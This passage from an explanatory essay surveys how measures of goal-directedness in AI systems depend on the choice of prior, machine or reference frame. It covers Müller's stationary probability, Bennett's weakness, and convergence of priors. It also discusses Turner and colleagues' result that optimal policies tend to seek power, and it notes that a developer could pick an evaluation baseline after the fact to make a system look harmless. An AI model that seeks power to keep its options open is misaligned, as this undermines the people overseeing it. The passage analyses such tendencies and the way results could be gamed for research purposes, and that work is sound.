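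Okcu and colleagues then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move, given the model's decoded beliefs and inferred values. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, which they interpret as greater consistency between beliefs and actions. But they inferred one set of values from the moves before reasoning and another from the moves after it, so some of the fall may come from the change in the values used to calculate the loss.

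In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use a model's own average behaviour as the baseline. They run a model on the same task many times and calculate the share of its error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent bias. A high share suggests that the model is not consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The share rose with model size in some experiments and fell in others. A low share doesn't prove that the model has a goal, since a stopped clock also makes the same error at the same time every day.

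## Four responses to dependence on the prior

Researchers have tried four ways of dealing with the choice of prior. They have looked for a universal machine that deserves to be the standard, kept only the conclusions that hold on every machine, proved results that hold for most priors, and accepted that claims about goals depend on the observer's choice of prior.

### Ranking machines by how easily they imitate one another

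Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts from the fact that a universal machine can be rigged to make any string the simplest. In his example, the string s is the result of a million coin tosses. The rigged machine prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary machine after reading the first bit.

The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one using one bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one, because those bits must specify s. Müller hoped that unnatural machines would be hard to imitate in general. If they were, a process in which machines imitate one another at random would rarely arrive at an unnatural one.

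The process starts at a universal machine and gives it one random bit. What the machine would do with the rest of its input defines another machine, and the process moves to that machine and repeats. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the process takes that bit. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed positive number, these shares would be weights that don't depend on where the process started. We could then use them to average the universal priors of all machines.

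Müller shows that the shares don't settle down in this way by constructing a series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Mᵢ first reads i bits. If they are all 0, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes the next machine in the series. The process moves from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. These probabilities multiply to about 0.29, which is the minimum chance that a process at M₁ never returns to it. Since every universal machine can reach every other, the long-run share of each one is then zero.

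The reason for the failure is clearer in a second proof. Suppose we rename everything that machines print, for example by swapping 0s and 1s. A universal machine is still universal after the renaming, and the bits that made it imitate another machine now make it imitate that machine's renamed version. Any long-run distribution would therefore give a machine and its renamed version equal weight, and so give a string and its new name equal probability. But for any two strings, some renaming turns one into the other, so all strings would have the same probability. Since there are infinitely many strings, that probability can't be positive, because the sum would be infinite, and can't be zero, because the machines do print strings.

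Smaller sets of machines can have a long-run distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set restarts as one fixed machine whenever a certain codeword appears in the input. With a ten-bit codeword, that fixed machine gets a weight of at least 1/1,024. But someone has to choose the codeword and the machine. Müller also proves that any set with a long-run distribution still has one after we rename all the outputs, so no such set is the only natural one. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence must fail, because the objects that strings describe have no unique encoding. We could describe a box of gas, for instance, by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first.

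The renaming argument undermines the hope of using a natural machine to infer what a person wants. One renaming reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, which turns Armstrong and Mindermann's pair (p, R) into (−p, −R). If a set of machines includes this renamed version of each of its members and has a long-run distribution, the two pairs get exactly the same weight. Averaging over the machines would remove any one machine's bias, but it would give no reason to think that Nora likes coffee rather than that she hates it and always chooses badly.

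A more modest rule requires short interpreters in both directions. It would exclude Müller's rigged machine, since one of the interpreters is a million bits long. But as Leike and Hutter point out, this rule only moves the choice to the reference machine.

### Very small languages

People could agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. They could still write programs in their favourite languages, but they would count the interpreters as background knowledge, which has a separate term in the paper's bounds. The paper also explains that we can build any finite body of background knowledge into the machine, so choosing a machine is much like choosing what to treat as already known.

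A very small language is an obvious candidate. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reviews several. Leonid Levin proposed a construction that he expected to differ from other natural ones by at most a few hundred bits, and perhaps only several tens. Chaitin based a definition on a version of Lisp. John Tromp used combinatory logic, in which programs consist only of functions applied to other functions, and compressed a universal program to 425 bits. According to the paper, nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's proposal.

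With a specific language, we can at least calculate the constants that theorems usually leave open. Tromp proved that in his language

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x*) + 1,876,

where x* is the shortest program for x. This inequality is closely related to the identity that helped to locate the dispute over Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture. The true constant may be smaller than 1,876, but a proved margin of that size can't settle a dispute that turns on a few hundred bits.

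Levin noted that complexity often appears in an exponent, so the constant by which complexities in two languages can differ is acceptable in practice only if it is no more than tens of bits. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate constants of between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, based on the fact that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes on early home computers.

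They also mention, not entirely seriously, that a large language model could supply the prior probabilities. Its training data would bring in much human experience that a tiny language lacks, but we would have to agree on which model and training data to use.

### Weak rules instead of short ones

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the dependence on the prior to the interpreter. AIXI's mind is a program that runs on a universal machine, and the machine's output acts on the world, so AIXI's success depends on the machine as well as the program. Bennett instead treats the mind as part of the world and the whole universe as the only machine, which leaves no interpreter between the mind and the world.

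He also replaces shortness with "weakness", the number of tasks a set of rules can complete. If several sets of rules fit the examples equally well, the learner should choose the weakest. For example, the ordinary rules of chess are weaker than a complete record of one game, because they apply to every game. Someone who has worked out the rules can play new games, while someone who has memorized a thousand games can only repeat them.

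Bennett reports a proof that, in this framework, maximizing weakness is necessary and sufficient for maximizing intelligence, whereas minimizing description length isn't necessary. Weakness also did substantially better than description length in his experiments, and it is computable if a finite number of basic programs is enough to describe the tasks.

Somebody still has to choose the basic programs. Suppose a robot has seen small red parcels go left, which fits both "red parcels go left" and "small parcels go left". If we distinguish three sizes and eight colours, the colour rule covers three kinds of parcel and the size rule covers eight, so the size rule is weaker. If we distinguish 20 sizes, only one of which counts as small, the colour rule covers 20 kinds and becomes the weaker one. Bennett can answer that the universe determines the right basic programs, but a learner has to work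 with its own. Counting also gives each task the same weight, which is a prior over tasks.

### Conclusions that hold on every machine

We can also keep only what is true on every universal machine, instead of looking for the right one. *Realism about the external world* builds a theory whose only predictions are those that don't change with the choice of machine.

Many results about Kolmogorov complexity hold whichever universal machine is used to define it. For example, Bauwens and colleagues discuss the theorem that the complexity of a pair of strings of length up to n is at most the sum of their complexities plus a term that grows like log n. The theorem still holds if a constant is added to every complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable on every machine, and so is any function that always stays within a constant of it. Other facts depend on the machine, but some of these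 are not worth keeping. For example, some universal machines give every string an even complexity, and others give every string an odd one.

This response works for infinite families of objects, but goals belong to particular systems. Any two complexity measures agree "up to a constant" on any finite list of strings, because the constant can be the largest difference on the list. Saying that a robot's goal has a complexity of 300 bits, up to a constant, therefore excludes nothing. For the same reason, using the universal prior as the baseline gave no fixed score for a single panel of 20 switches.

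If we know the constant, we can state the margin of error. This works well for large quantities. Kolmogorov's example was *War and Peace*, which has a complexity of millions of bits, so a few hundred bits hardly matter. For Kosoy's measure g, a difference of 300 bits between machines left a score of 18,500 uncertain by 600 bits. But if the difference is 10,000 bits, the low end of Bauwens and colleagues' estimate, the margin is 20,000 bits, and the same agent could score about zero.

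Comparisons are more fragile, because the difference between two large complexities can be small. In an example from statistics, Bauwens and colleagues judge whether an event is too improbable to be chance by multiplying its probability by 2^C, where C is its complexity, since about 2^C events are at least as simple. An event with a complexity of 100 bits and a probability of 2^(−1000) scores 2^(−900). An event with a complexity of 1,000 bits and a probability of 2^(−2000) scores 2^(−1000), so it is stronger evidence against chance. On a machine that adds 200 bits to the second complexity and none to the first, the order reverses, but both events are still overwhelming evidence against chance.

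### Whether more data brings agreement

Perhaps observers can start with different priors and let the evidence bring them together. A theorem supports this for predictions made with universal priors. Any two universal priors give positive probability to the same events, so as shared data accumulate, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event almost surely shrinks to zero.

Neth accepts the theorem but argues that nobody can benefit from it. No universal prior is computable, so a person or an AI system has to use a computable approximation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Each bit of this sequence is whichever value has the lower probability under the prior, given the bits before it, or 0 if there is a tie. That probability is never above one half, so the whole infinite sequence has probability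 zero. The sequence is computable because the prior is.

Different priors can rule out different sequences. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a fair coin produces the bits, and another gives equal weight to the fair coin and to "zeros forever". After 20 zeros in a row, the second considers "zeros forever" about a million times as likely as the coin, while the first still gives "zeros forever" a probability of zero, and more zeros widen the gap. These forecasters are crude, but two serious approximations to the universal prior can also rule out different sequences. Neth cites a theorem that if one forecaster gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in near-total disagreement.

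The dilemma is that the universal priors converge but can't be computed, while their computable approximations may never converge. We could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would undermine the universal prior's appeal, which was that it ruled out no computable pattern in advance. Alternatively, a forecaster might actually hold an uncomputable prior and use approximations only to calculate. Neth doubts this because it seems plausible that a physical system can only represent and act on a computable prior.

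Neth's argument doesn't rule out agreement in practice. Two forecasters who give positive weight to the same short list of hypotheses can expect to converge, but their choice of list is a substantive assumption about the world.

For goals, even the universal priors wouldn't be enough, because the theorem covers only events in the data. The two observers of the straight corridor agree on all of those events and still disagree about what the agent wants. And an agent with a dogmatic prior may never collect the data.

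### Results that hold for most priors

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), look for facts about goals that don't depend much on which goals are likely. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the highest expected total reward an agent can get from s onwards, and the average is over reward functions drawn from a distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

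Suppose a robot is in a hallway between a lounge and a kitchen. It can stay where it is or move to either room. It can return from the lounge, but the kitchen door locks behind it. The reward depends only on the room. Let D draw the three rewards independently, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A robot in the kitchen can only collect the kitchen's reward, so its power is 1/2. A robot in the hallway can go straight to the best of the three rooms, so its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

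These numbers depend on D. If D always gave the kitchen a reward of 1 and the other rooms 0, the hallway and the kitchen would both have a power of 1. Turner and colleagues therefore also consider what happens when we shuffle the same rewards among the states. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 5, there are six ways to assign them. An optimal robot locks itself in the kitchen in the two cases where the kitchen gets the 5, and stays out in the other four.

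The same reasoning applies to a whole prior. We can make six versions of any prior over reward functions by permuting the three rooms. The probability that the kitchen is the best room can be above one half in at most two of them, so at least four don't favour the kitchen. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for larger environments in which one action leaves more options open than another, and conclude that optimal policies tend to keep options open.

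This is better than choosing one prior and hoping it is right. But counting permutations gives each one equal weight, which is itself a choice. If we know the designers wanted a clean kitchen, the two versions that favour the kitchen may be the only relevant ones.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. If the kitchen consists of ten tiles, each with its own reward, there are 12 states. The best state is in the kitchen in ten twelfths of the permutations, so most versions now send the robot in. This result partly reflects the environment, since a robot that cares about tiles has more options in the kitchen, but it also reflects our assumption that the robot's goals can depend on tiles.

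A simplicity prior wouldn't treat permutations equally either. With a million states, specifying an arbitrary permutation takes about 18 million bits. If a simple reward function gives every state a different reward, nearly all its permuted versions are so complex that they get almost no weight.

We can try to repair the argument by using only simple permutations. For each reward function that makes the kitchen the best room, we swap the rewards of the kitchen and the lounge. If this adds at most c bits to the function's description, the reward functions that favour the lounge have at least 2^(−c) times the weight of those that favour the kitchen. With c = 10, this bound is only about a thousandth, which is too low to show that the robot will probably stay out. The constant c also depends on the universal machine.

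### Accepting a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't say whether a system is an agent without first making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal, and they argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice.

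When a person uses a stick to feel the way ahead, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.

Whether a system counts as the source of its actions may also depend on the choice of variables, although this seems a more factual question. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls over because a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues point to a formal method for finding agents in causal models, under which the same system can count as an agent with one set of variables and not with another.

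Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, and so perfectly achieves the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To dismiss this goal as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

Whether a policy adapts depends on what we count as a change. A policy that gives a fixed action for each state adapts in the sense that it acts differently in different states, but not in the sense that its response to a given state changes.

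Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They claim only that two plausible frames give different answers about the source of actions in some cases, and their claim about adaptation covers only "many" systems. All plausible frames may therefore agree about some systems, and I think it would be reasonable to call the answers they agree on objective. Abel and colleagues also don't say how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a criterion.

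Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. A mouse that runs through a maze towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could test some of these possibilities by changing the maze, but there is always a more detailed goal to consider. The models also usually treat one agent at a time. If two mice compete for the cheese and each has to guess what the other will do, the calculations quickly become too large.

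Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system solves the problem. A mouse might search for something yellow without representing cheese, and whether this amounts to searching for cheese depends on what is in the maze. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights.

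The experiment is weak evidence for a claim about goals. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks should reveal which task it learned, so its weights must contain that information. Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, which makes the information hard to extract from the raw weights.

### What a stated baseline can deliver

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that these measures remain useful if researchers state their assumptions. A stronger reply is that some results are exact once we fix the frame. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents with a known utility function. Suppose an agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine how good each option is, and the agent responds almost optimally to a wide range of known changes in its environment. Then, apart from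 rare special cases, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its utility. If its responses are optimal, the model is exact.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works only in patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B cures 60 per cent of all patients. The experimenters vary the share of patients who have the condition, and the agent switches from B to A when the share reaches 75 per cent. If the agent cares only about cures, it must be acting as if A cures 0.6/0.75, or 80 per cent, of patients with the condition.

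If we don't know the agent's utility function, we can't draw this conclusion. Perhaps A has side effects, and the agent values a cure by A only 80 per cent as much as a cure by B. The same switch then implies that A cures every patient with the condition. Levine makes the general point that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. We can still predict the agent's choices without agreeing on its goal. Under both accounts, if B's cure rate falls to 40 per cent, the agent will switch when half of the patients have the condition.

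A stated baseline also lets other people recalculate a result. If two baselines never differ by more than a factor of 2ᶜ in the probability they give to any outcome, Yudkowsky's scores under them differ by at most c bits. For the panel with 20 switches, the spring baseline makes "all up" about 2¹⁷ times as probable as equal weights do, which is why the score drops from 20 bits to 3. Readers can make this conversion if a researcher reports the outcome, the preference ordering and the baseline, but not from the score alone.

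Treating goals as relative to a frame causes more trouble when we have to act on them. If two frames predict different behaviour, we can test them, as Orseau and colleagues do with agents and devices. But Nora's behaviour fits "she likes coffee" and "she wants to give it up" equally well. A robot deciding whether to serve her a cup needs a normative assumption, which it can't get from knowing that her goal is relative to a frame.

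A developer who wants a system to look harmless could wait for the results and then pick the baseline that gives the lowest score. Choosing the baseline before the test would prevent this, but wouldn't guarantee that the baseline is sensible.
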